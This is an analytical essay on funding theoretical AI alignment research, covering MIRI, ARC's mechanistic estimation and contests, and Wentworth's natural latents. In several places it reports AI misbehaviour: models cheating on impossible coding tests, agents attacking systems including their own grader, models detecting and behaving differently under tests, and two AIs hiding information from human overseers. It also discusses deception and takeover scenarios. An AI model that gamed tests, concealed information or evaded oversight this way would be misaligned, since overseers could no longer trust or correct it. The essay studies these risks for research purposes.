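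Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI modelled such guesses as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and its price is the probability the reasoner gives it. They built an algorithm that sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits.

For example, the market might have to price an endless list of claims that some very distant digit of π is a 7, long before anyone can check them. About one in ten of these claims is true. If the price stayed at 30 cents, a trader could sell one share in every claim and gain an average of 20 cents per share. The profits would grow without limit, so the algorithm must eventually bring the price close to 10 cents, even though it cannot yet calculate the digits.

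The algorithm goes through a list of all possible trading strategies, adding more of them over time to a single combined trader. It searches for prices at which this trader can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true.

This is an elegant solution to a clearly stated problem, and a machine learning researcher could recognise its quality without sharing MIRI's views on alignment. But it is far too slow to use, and its guarantees apply only in the long run, with no practical bound on how long that is. It also does not explain how to give a neural network a goal or how to find out what goal a network has.

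MIRI soon became harder to judge because in 2018 it decided to keep most of its new research private by default. In 2019 Open Philanthropy still gave it another $2,652,500 over two years, and saw the basic arguments for and against funding it much as before. In 2020 MIRI announced that the research direction it had started in 2017 had largely failed. In 2024 it gave priority to policy and public communication, and later that year it closed its agent foundations team.

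This fits Open Philanthropy's original doubts but does not confirm them. The reviewers had assessed a different research direction from the one MIRI gave up in 2020, and MIRI changed its priorities partly because it expected dangerous AI to arrive before research could solve the problem. The secrecy may have been reasonable if the results could also have made AI more capable, but it prevented outsiders from finding mistakes or building on the work.

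### The Alignment Research Center's numerical target

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano now heads, used to have a similar problem. It wanted to explain neural networks mathematically but had "no particular benchmark" for judging whether its methods were good enough, according to its *Competing with sampling* (2025). ARC now tries to predict a network's average behaviour at least as accurately as someone could by running it on random inputs.

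Suppose that a detector marks each output of an AI model as catastrophic or not, and that a developer wants to know how often catastrophes happen. Running the model on N random inputs gives an estimate whose expected squared error is

variance / N

where the variance measures how much the result differs from one input to the next. This works badly for rare events, since a developer has to run the model about a million times to see one event with a probability of one in a million.

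Knowing the network's structure can make it easier to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. In an example from ARC, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Their joint probability is one in 10¹⁸, so observing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would take about three million runs.

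ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for every type of network, an algorithm can estimate the average output at least as accurately as N random samples, in about the time that N runs would take. The algorithm would read the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a short explanation of the network's structure. ARC expects an algorithm that never does worse than sampling to do much better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit.

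The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closed it by requiring the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions. Anyone who writes a research milestone could guard against similar loopholes by requiring one result to work for many randomly chosen cases.

The algorithm must also be mechanistic, which means that its estimate may not rely on untested inputs behaving like tested ones. Suppose its only explanation is an argument that the average output should be 0, and a hundred tested inputs then all give 1. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic one would stay very close to 0, because nothing in its explanation connects those hundred inputs with the rest.

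That answer is badly wrong if the network always outputs 1. ARC replies that such a regularity must have a short explanation, and that the algorithm would give the right answer once it had that explanation. The rule is this strict because a deceptive model could behave well on every test and differently elsewhere. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so researchers could disagree about whether a successful method qualifies.

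### What the 2026 result covers

In May 2026, Wilson Wu and colleagues at ARC met the target for one kind of network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. "Random" means the network is untrained, so its weights still have their random starting values.

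Their method, cumulant propagation, starts with the known distribution of the inputs. It calculates the average activation of each neuron in the first layer, how much the activations vary and how they vary together. It then uses these to calculate the same quantities for the next layer, and so on to the output, without running the network.

For a network with n units in each layer, the calculation takes about n times less work than similarly accurate sampling, if the required accuracy is high and the network is wide enough. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that in tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the calculation sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. Using as much computation as N random samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below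 30%.

ARC introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, but says it found the details that make the method accurate only after it set out to beat sampling. Although this is the researchers' own account, it is good evidence that a numerical target can help theorists as well as engineers.

The method often takes longer than sampling on real hardware, because ARC did not optimise the code, and it performs worse on deeper networks. Its most important limitation is that it depends on the weights being random, while every useful AI system has trained weights. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step is to track how training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

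*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists everything the plan needs. The right column summarises his account of each part.

| What ARC needs | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimates of behaviour from a network's weights | Working for wide random networks |
| A way to find structure during training and use it in the estimates | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
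| A way to handle real inputs, such as users' questions | Clear technical questions, but little work on them |
| A mathematical definition of what the AI should do | Little recent work; in Winer's view the most neglected part |
| A test for good results produced for the wrong reasons (optional) | Nobody has stated a precise conjecture |

The numerical target mainly measures progress on the first row. ARC could keep improving its estimates for random networks for years without advancing on the other rows.

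The second row also faces a theoretical obstacle. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no analysis of the finished network could explain it. ARC therefore plans to watch the training and record each structure as it forms.

### What ARC would count as failure

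ARC's researchers have said more explicitly than most theorists what would discourage them. Winer wrote, without setting a date, that good solutions to small examples of the structure problem would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he puts the chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network at under 50%. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

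In the comments he added that ARC is prepared to give up on a method if it does not scale as well as training does. This criterion is useful because developers know how much computation training takes. If explaining a network takes about as much computation as training it, developers who can train the network can also explain it. If the computation needed for explanation grows with the square of the computation needed for training, a network that takes a thousand times more computation to train takes a million times more to explain.

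The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also has a set of small test cases called *AlgZoo*. These are trained networks with fewer than 1,500 weights, compared with many billions in the leading language models. ARC thinks nobody is close to fully understanding the AlgZoo networks, and Christiano said explaining them would be a huge milestone. One reader replied that he had already calculated the accuracy of several of them exactly from their weights, but his code is private, so others cannot check whether his method amounts to an explanation in ARC's sense.

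### Wentworth's natural abstractions

John Wentworth's research in agent foundations has no comparable score. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he still aims to "sort out our fundamental confusions about agency and abstraction" well enough to understand the concepts inside an AI system. He would then look for a concept that describes a good goal and redirect the system towards it.

This could work only if the system's concepts correspond to human ones. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) investigated when they are guaranteed to. A latent variable is something a reasoner does not observe directly but uses to explain observations. For example, someone who sees two long series of tosses of the same coin might explain both by the coin's bias.

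Once you know the bias, knowing the first series doesn't help you predict the second. You can also estimate the bias accurately from either series alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it has both properties, at least approximately.

The basic theorem has a short proof in the exact case. Suppose that Alice's concept can be worked out from either of two sets of observations alone, and that Bob's concept accounts for everything the two sets have in common:

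1. If you know Bob's concept, the two sets of observations are independent.
2. Alice's concept can be calculated from the first set or from the second, and both calculations give the same answer.
3. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies.
4. Once you know Bob's concept, Alice's concept is therefore fixed, so it can be translated from his.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved that the result holds approximately when its conditions are nearly satisfied, which matters because real concepts are never exact. However, the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about what they will observe, whereas a superhuman AI would be useful, and dangerous, largely because it could predict things that people could not.

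Their research has also had a serious setback. A natural latent may contain some randomness of its own, and they wanted to prove that whenever such a latent exists, one without that randomness also exists. They offered a $500 bounty for a proof but then found one themselves. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, they wrote that they expected the result to be the foundation of nearly all their later work on natural latents.

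Two outside researchers who had planned to try for the bounty studied the proof instead. After about 20 hours they found a "fatal flaw", as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the proof and did not publish a new one until August 2026, about a year later.

A funder who paid for the theorem when it was first published would have bought an invalid proof. A small bounty and an open forum were enough to expose the mistake, which might have gone unnoticed for much longer in private research like MIRI's. A formal check in Lean would have rejected the invalid step immediately. But even a correct proof would not show whether natural latents help anyone align an AI system.

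To test the natural latents agenda, a funder has to look at real data and networks. Wentworth and Lorell point out that natural latents are fairly easy to look for in a dataset. A researcher searches for three variables, each of which accounts for the connection between the other two. It would count against the agenda if such variables turned out to be rare, if the concepts that matter for alignment did not satisfy the theory's conditions, or if researchers using the theory found nothing in neural networks that they had not already found with simpler methods.

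### Prizes for alignment ideas

In early 2022, ARC paid for partial ideas about how to get a model to report what it knows, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, whereas the Clay Mathematics Institute offers its prizes for complete solutions.

ARC illustrated the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief places a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the system might know that the diamond is gone even though the picture looks normal. People could train the system to answer questions by rewarding answers that seem correct to them. But as long as people can judge the training examples correctly, a system that says what a person watching the camera would believe earns the same rewards as one that reports what it knows. In the contest, ARC asked for a training method that would reliably produce a system that reports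 what it knows.

ARC judged each proposal by looking for a counterexample, an imaginable network for which the method would produce the wrong kind of answer. It received 197 proposals and spent $274,000 on 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody solved the problem or won the maximum prize of $50,000.

The entries gave ARC new approaches to examine. Some contestants suggested rewarding the system for answers that helped another AI, since that AI would presumably need the truth. ARC's counterexample was that the two systems could hide useful information in the wording of answers that told people something else. The prize money therefore gave ARC a better understanding of the difficulties and a list of people with good ideas. But only ARC's staff could grade the entries, because a proposal counted as broken when they found a counterexample that convinced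 them.

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) could set a contest that a computer could grade. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited people to use a fixed amount of arithmetic to estimate the average output of random networks. Contestants could use any method, including sampling and AI-written code, but ARC strongly expected the best methods to be mechanistic.

AIcrowd, the company that ran the contest with ARC, scored each entry by its squared error, reduced by up to half if the entry used less computation than allowed. To stop contestants from tuning their programs to particular networks, it planned to decide the final ranking on networks that nobody had seen.

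The first phase did not go as ARC had expected. The best methods were mostly variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The networks had 32 layers, while those in the tests ARC had reported in May had four hidden layers, and ARC already knew that its method struggled with depth. For the second phase, which closed in October, the organisers halved the depth and made the networks four times as wide so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive.

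| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Units in each layer | 256 | 1,024 |
| Total prizes | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Part reserved for the best idea | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The change is defensible, because ARC wanted new mechanistic methods and had said from the start that it would vary the networks. But success in the second phase should not lead a funder to disregard the first-phase result, in which sampling won on networks that ARC chose before it saw the entries.

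The contest also showed that entries can score well without adding to shared understanding. One contestant examined 1,405 graded entries and found 864 that beat his own, nearly all without a published explanation. *A technique census of Phase 1* concludes that "score prizes reward silence, contribution prizes reward publishing". The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had foreseen this and reserved a fifth of the money for ideas. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), these prizes go to the method that ARC thinks most improves its understanding, so even a contest with a numerical score relied partly on expert judgement.

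### Dividing the work among outside specialists

The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, partly paid for ARC's work on random networks. It offers researchers grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and its advisers include the theoretical computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser and the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio.

The institute published a list of open problems sorted by academic field, such as complexity theory, game theory, learning theory and cognitive science, so a complexity theorist can apply without having worked on alignment before. This selects for a different kind of researcher than MIRI attracted. It also addresses Open Philanthropy's main difficulty in 2016, which was that hardly anyone was qualified to judge both the mathematics and its relevance. The institute has already decided that solving the listed problems would be useful,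 so specialists only have to assess whether an applicant is likely to solve one.

The arrangement relies heavily on that earlier decision. If the institute has translated an alignment problem into the wrong mathematical problem, excellent mathematicians may solve it without helping anyone. The arrangement also excludes research that nobody can yet state as a problem in an established field, which includes much of agent foundations. ARC's work suits the arrangement well. Winer thinks ARC could easily ask one academic to extend its estimates to transformers, the networks behind language models, and another to extend them to a different kind of computation.

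### The dispute over feedback and measures

Some researchers and funders think theorists go wrong when they do not work with real systems. Open Philanthropy complained in 2016 that MIRI had little practical experience with machine learning. It expected safety research to be "most effective when closely coupled with cutting-edge machine learning research".

Wentworth replies that trial and error works only where developers can see their mistakes, and that the greatest danger lies elsewhere. Christiano adds that further failures may not teach researchers much. He sees no important conceptual difference between a model that hacks a company to earn a reward and one that tries to take over a government: "you just scale up similar behavior to smarter and smarter models".

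That is a good reason to start on theory now rather than wait for more accidents, but a weaker reason to do theory without experiments, because experiments also test the theorist's own methods. ARC strongly expected mechanistic methods to win its contest. It learned otherwise within weeks because it had asked people to try, and it could hardly have learned this from another year of proofs about very wide networks.

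Other researchers worry more about bad measures than about missing ones. Christiano expects that training models to pass tests of good behaviour could make them better at avoiding punishment. He thinks an AI with ambitious goals of its own "would be much more worrying but might actually look more aligned". A developer who trusted the tests would then become more confident as the danger grew, while one without tests might remain cautious.

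A commenter on Christiano's post went further and doubted that developers have any alignment techniques worth measuring. He said that recent cybersecurity incidents had occurred at roughly the same rate in all models, although their developers had invested very different amounts in alignment. If he is right, higher scores on alignment tests have not yet made much difference to this kind of harm. But incident rates are an imperfect measure too, because they also depend on how many people use a model, what they use it for and how carefully the developer looks for incidents.

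Christiano thinks there is a 70–80% chance that existing methods will not fundamentally break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In those worlds, developers could still fail by applying the methods badly, and imperfect tests could help them do better. A misleading measure is most dangerous in hard worlds, where existing methods do break down, and these are the worlds that matter to a funder of a hard-world agenda.

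ARC's own measure is open to a related objection. Another commenter argued that even a complete explanation of a network's computation would not reveal which of its actions people would approve of, since that depends on their intentions and circumstances. Answering a different reader's question about chess programs, Christiano said that the method would never report that a model is trying to take over. He said developers could instead estimate how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong, and that this estimate should rise sharply when the model starts trying to take over. That partly meets the objection, because people would still decide what counts as wrong.

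Christiano conceded that this approach fails if the AI can hide the evidence from investigators. This is the same diamond-and-camera problem that the 2022 contest did not solve. A better score for estimating the behaviour of random networks would not indicate progress on it either.

Still, ARC's experience suggests that some measure is better than none. It worked for years without a benchmark and, by its own account, progressed faster once it had one. A funder can also ask for results on trained networks, which would reduce the risk of being misled. AlgZoo is suitable because its networks are small enough for anyone to compare an estimate with the true behaviour. If ARC still cannot explain a network with a few hundred weights by the end of 2027, further gains on random networks would be weak evidence that its plan is working.

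## Where the three precedents fail for alignment

Seven differences limit what an alignment funder can copy from fusion, the ARPA agencies and mathematics. One is the deadline, since developers may have built AI systems far more capable than today's by the end of 2027. Fusion scientists and mathematicians have often missed their dates by years and still produced something valuable, but alignment researchers may not be able to do the same.

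### An alignment result can arrive too late

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) achieved ignition ten years late, and Euler's theorem was not used in cryptography for two centuries. Neither delay made the result worthless. An alignment method, however, has to exist before developers build the system that needs it. This makes fusion a weaker precedent for alignment, and mathematics weaker still, because patience is the main thing a patron of mathematics offers.

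But people may not have to finish the work themselves. The forum user Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even a hopelessly incomplete agenda is useful if AI researchers can continue it. Suppose an agenda needs ten years of work at human speed, the deadline is three years away, and AI researchers become good enough to take over for the third year. People would then only need to get the agenda far enough in the first two years for AI researchers to continue it.

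| Speed of the AI researchers | If nobody works on it before then | If people work on it for two years first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times human speed | Unfinished | Unfinished |
| 9 times | Unfinished | Finished |
| 20 times | Finished | Finished |

If the human work only saves labour, it changes the outcome only when AI researchers are between eight and ten times as fast as people. Nesov's main point, though, was that without a written agenda, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement of what to study, and speed does not help if the AI never works on the right problem.

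In a comment on the post, Charbel-Raphaël objected that distant theory takes time away from policy and the safety of existing systems. He guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful, and warned that a flawed agenda could mislead AI researchers.

How much this matters depends on how likely a short timeline is. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering both the probability of each timeline and the impact possible in it. An agenda that keeps a tenth of its value on a short timeline loses 45% of its expected value if the chance of a short timeline is 50%, and 81% if the chance is 90%.

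Another commenter, Nikola Jurkovic, argued that AI researchers will continue an agenda only if whoever directs them wants it, so its supporters need to convince the leading AI companies. Wentworth disagreed because he expected outsiders to be able to use nearly the best models themselves, as long as one leading company sells access. Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Wentworth's prediction could still hold if another leading company sells access, but if Anthropic's competitors also paused releases, outsiders would have to use older models.

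### How much of the research AI can take over

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The non-profit METR then spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance probably accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

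AI has also begun to do alignment research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had found training methods that reduced ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and flattery. The best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. But Anthropic cautioned that its tests are only proxies for real misalignment and that it had not checked whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

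Those agents could try a method, read the score and try again. For harder questions, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree about the right answer, from fuzzy ones, on which they may not. Proving a theorem is crisp, while deciding what an experiment implies about a future AI is fuzzy. People often judge fuzzy questions badly. If they train an AI to produce research they approve of, its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones they are least likely to notice.

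Yudkowsky and Wentworth have a similar worry, which *Training AI to do alignment research* sums up as "garbage-in, garbage-out". There is already some evidence of research-like work that looks better than it is. When testers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time.

Nesov's argument therefore works best for agendas with precise, checkable results. Volunteers needed only a day to check the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026. They could check a formal proof about a safety guarantee in the same way, but they could not use a proof checker to decide whether an AI's new definition of agency is the right one.

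AI's weakness at fuzzy tasks might also postpone the deadline. In *AI Takeoff*, the forum user ronbodkin (2026) modelled how AI's judgement of which results matter in practice affects the date when AI surpasses top human experts. The modelled date is June 2027 if this judgement improves as fast as AI's other research skills, and February 2029 if it improves only a sixth as fast. The extra twenty months would help human researchers, but they would help less with an agenda that relies on AI to finish it, because the AI researchers would lack this judgement.

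### How far a slowdown might move the deadline

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. Dean Ball, one of the signatories, said in a comment quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. Such a slowdown would give researchers more time than they would otherwise have, but less than if progress continued at its present speed.

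Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers could greatly reduce the risk by spending an extra year or two on alignment. In November he proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027.

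These waits would delay superintelligence by much less than a year. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added them to a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays were this short because researchers kept using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international agreement.

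The deadline could also be nearer than expected. After METR published its assessment, Christiano warned that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

A delay of a few months could give researchers time to finish an alignment method that is almost ready, but not an agenda that needs five more years. A waiting period might also give alignment research a short head start. As The Straits Times describes it, Anthropic's rule stops a new model from helping to build its successors. Alignment research would get that head start if the company let the model work on it in the meantime, but people would then be relying on a model they had only begun to check.

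Because the date is so uncertain, a funder should favour work that keeps some value if it stops early. It can ask each team to write up its open questions, failed approaches and tests every six months, clearly enough for a stranger or an AI to continue the work. It can also pay people to do the less well-defined parts first, such as definitions, and leave long proofs and calculations until AI can do them cheaply.

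### No theory of success

Lawson could calculate in 1955 what a fusion plasma has to achieve, but nobody can yet do the same for an aligned AI. This weakens the fusion precedent most, but it also weakens the ARPA-E precedent, because ARPA-E's directors could set a target price for a battery.

Alignment researchers can't test whether a powerful AI would do serious harm by giving it the chance. As Bowkis and colleagues explain, researchers have to measure something else, such as honesty in a test, and then judge how much they can infer from it about the danger. A result from a small model may not hold for a larger one, and the measure may not track what people care about. Anthropic dealt with part of the first problem by repeating its test on a larger model. The second problem is harder, and fusion physicists largely avoided it because they could derive their measure from theory.

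A measure can still be useful without a theory behind it. Speech researchers funded by DARPA compared error rates without knowing when anyone would solve speech recognition, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says a numerical target improved its work. But a low error rate is close to what users want from speech recognition, while estimating a random network's output accurately is still far from making an AI safe.

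Milestones for alignment should therefore cover specific results, such as a prediction about a trained network, rather than overall progress. Before starting work, the team should also write down what evidence would show that the measure no longer tracks the goal. The funder can then pay someone outside the team to look for that evidence.

### No buyer who proves the result by using it

NASA could see whether the cargo it was paying for had arrived. A company that uses an alignment method and sees its AI behave well learns much less about whether the method worked, since the AI might have behaved equally well without the method. Milestone payments are also a much weaker incentive without the prospect of later sales.

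AI companies may still adopt good methods voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

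This account of Anthropic's strategy comes from its chief executive. Even if it is accurate, the competition it describes favours practices that cost little and that recruits and customers can recognise. It gives companies much less reason to work on a proof about future systems, especially if applying the proof makes a model slower.

Legislation could create stronger demand. Amodei proposes compulsory risk assessments and outside testing. If these became law, developers might pay for methods that satisfy the evaluators, but the evaluators would still have to work out which methods deserve approval.

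In the value formula, the lack of a buyer lowers the chance that anyone uses the result. A funder can raise that chance by finding a user before paying for the later stages of a project. For example, an AI company could state in advance how accurate and fast a method must be before its engineers will try it. The funder should not require this for early theory, because engineers cannot yet say what they would need from it.

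### Few chances to repeat the decisive trial

After a disappointing experiment, the NIF team could improve the capsule and fire again. Physicists have corrected even very widespread mistakes by experiment. In the nineteenth century, most of them believed that light travels through an invisible substance, the aether, until an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 made them give it up. Bowkis and colleagues contrast this example with alignment, where a company may release a very capable AI before anyone finds the error if researchers wrongly conclude that it is safe.

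One plan is for each generation of AI to help people decide whether the next one is safe. If each decision has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row are right is only about 60%. A single wrong decision could defeat the plan, whereas a fusion team that is wrong once in twenty experiments loses some time and money. This difference also weakens the ARPA model as a precedent, because an ARPA programme can succeed even if most of its projects fail.

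Amodei replies that researchers can now learn a lot from existing models. He compares studying the weak models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Since then, a group of OpenAI's agents has attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including the one that graded their work. The damage was small, so developers could learn from the failure and try again.

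That helps with models at or below today's level. But current models often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning or deceive in obvious ways, so a method that works on them may fail on an AI that hides its intentions better.

Failures are therefore worth paying for while they are harmless. A team could predict where its method will fail before trying it on a larger model, and the funder could pay for the test whatever the result. A team that correctly predicts several failures probably understands its method better than one that has only seen its method succeed.

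### A model may behave differently during a test

Unlike a plasma in a fusion experiment, an AI model can sometimes tell when it is being tested. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the evidence that it was aligned.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases, but detects 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 tests it will misbehave about once, so the testers will estimate a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true figure. More tests of the same kind would only make them more confident in the wrong estimate. This is a serious problem for milestone payments, which depend on a test both sides trust.

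The problem makes ordinary alignment tests less valuable but makes some hard-world agendas more valuable, such as mathematical safety guarantees and ARC's estimates from a network's weights, because these don't depend on how a model behaves in tests.

If a milestone depends on behaviour, the team should have to show that the model could not recognise the test, for instance by checking whether it can distinguish test cases from records of ordinary use. Even a file name may reveal the test. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that saves its test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can see the name.

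### Results may also speed up AI

Patrons of mathematics normally want their researchers to publish everything. In alignment, a published result might help companies build more capable AI sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but Anthropic also has trade secrets to protect, and outsiders cannot check how much each motive counted.

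For most hard-world theory the danger is probably small. AI companies already do an enormous amount of capabilities research, and they gain little from a theorem about untrained networks. Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. Outsiders found the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's proof only because they could read it.

The danger is greater for methods that make training or automated research more efficient. By Gould and Bostock's figures, a discovery that brought superintelligence forward by 37 days would cancel the whole benefit of Anthropic's 14-day wait.

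A grant agreement can make publication the default and state who may delay it, for how long and for what reasons. If a result stays private, at least two specialists from outside the team should still check it.

### Few reviewers, who often share assumptions

Alignment has a smaller pool of independent experts than engineering or mathematics. Four technical advisers, including Christiano, Amodei and Olah, helped Open Philanthropy assess MIRI in 2016. Ten years later, Christiano heads ARC and Amodei runs Anthropic, where Olah also works. They are able people, but a funder who consults all three does not get opinions from three separate traditions. ARPA-E can find new directors and reviewers among thousands of engineers, and Flexner could rely on experts' agreement about mathematicians because it came from a large and old profession.

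Shared assumptions can make evidence look much stronger than it is. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest an AI is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. Suppose the initial chance of scheming is 50%, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers were independent, they would reduce the chance to 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, which would make the papers worthless, the chance of scheming is still about 10%. Ten favourable reviews of a grant proposal can mislead a funder in the same way if they all rely on the same assumption.

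Alignment researchers disagree in public, often fiercely, and the UK's Alignment Project has brought in mathematicians and computer scientists from other fields. But a few insiders still choose the problems these newcomers work on.

A funder could ask each reviewer which assumption, if false, would most change their verdict. Six reviews that depend on the same assumption should count for little more than one review. The funder could also test reviewers' judgement by showing them early papers from finished projects they don't know and asking them to predict the results.

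### How much each difference changes the funder's choice

| Rank | Difference | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deadline | It can make excellent research worthless, and better terms for the grant cannot prevent this |
| 2 | No theory of success | It rules out payment for overall progress, so it largely decides the form of support |
| 3 | Few reviewers with shared assumptions | Without a progress measure, the funder depends on their judgement for most decisions |
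| 4 | No buyer | The funder can partly make up for this by finding a user early |
| 5 | Different behaviour in tests | It spoils many milestones for work on existing models, but few for mathematics |
| 6 | Few repeated trials | It matters enormously to developers, but it affects all hard-world agendas, so it seldom decides which one to fund |
| 7 | Faster AI progress | It usually affects what a team publishes, not whether to fund it |

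This ranking is a judgement, made for a funder of hard-world agendas. A funder of experiments on the newest models should move the fifth and seventh differences up. If governments agreed on a ten-year slowdown, the lack of a theory would become the biggest problem.

### Practices that still work

Independent checking still works despite all seven differences, provided that the funder applies it to a narrow claim. A proof checker can reject an invalid theorem, and a second team can test a prediction about a small network. Neither check requires a buyer or a complete theory of alignment. Letting researchers choose their methods also still makes sense, since nobody knows which will work.

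Funders can also keep ARPA-E's freedom to revise milestones, as long as they record each original milestone and the reason for changing it. The deadline makes this freedom more useful, because a new AI model may make half of a research plan unnecessary within months.

Manso's case for tolerating early failure applies only partly to alignment, because it depends on having time for a second attempt. If there is time for only one attempt, researchers should use the best method they already know. But if AI researchers can make the second attempt in a few months, people can still use the first to try something new.

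## A worked funding plan for a hard-world agenda

This plan is for an imaginary team of theorists that costs £2m a year. Like the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the team wants to work out from a neural network's weights how often the network would do something disastrous. The plan's dates, prices and probabilities are assumptions that a real funder would replace with its own.

The funder pays the team's costs as they arise, because researchers with nothing to sell could not cover them while waiting for reviewers to verify a milestone. It first spends £0.5m on three months of work towards an early test. If it continues, it spends £2m on the next year of work.

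The yearly cost is realistic. Open Philanthropy's list of grants, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $1,557,000 (about £1.2m) for the operating expenses of Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training. Grants often cover only part of an organisation's costs. In 2017, for example, a grant of $1.25m a year covered about half of MIRI's budget, so MIRI was spending close to £2m a year.

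Some alignment funds are too small for such a team. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) Alignment Project awarded at most £1m per grant in 2025. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund had £27m in total, so its first 60 projects received at most £450,000 each on average. The team would need a larger funder or several small ones.

### The claim and what could sink it

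The team begins by writing down the claim that its agenda must establish, in a form that could turn out to be false:

> For a trained network, our method can estimate the chance of a specified harmful act to within a factor of ten, even if nobody has ever seen the act, and with no more computation than the training took.

*Returning to ARC* defines success for Christiano's ARC in a similar way, but without numbers. ARC would have to find explanations automatically and efficiently, do so for models trained on real-world data, and answer questions that sampling cannot.

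The team then lists the assumptions that could sink the claim, with the cheapest way to check each one.

| Assumption | Cheapest check |
|---|---|
| Whatever a trained network does has an explanation | Look for one in a network with a few hundred weights |
| Finding it takes little more computation than training | Compare the two costs for networks of several sizes |
| The method can follow the changes that training makes | Track one small network from start to finish |
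| Researchers can describe real inputs well enough | Try the method on real data where the answer is known |
| People can specify the harmful act | Ask two groups to label the same 200 cases |
| The result will arrive before developers need it | Compare the timetable with several forecasts |
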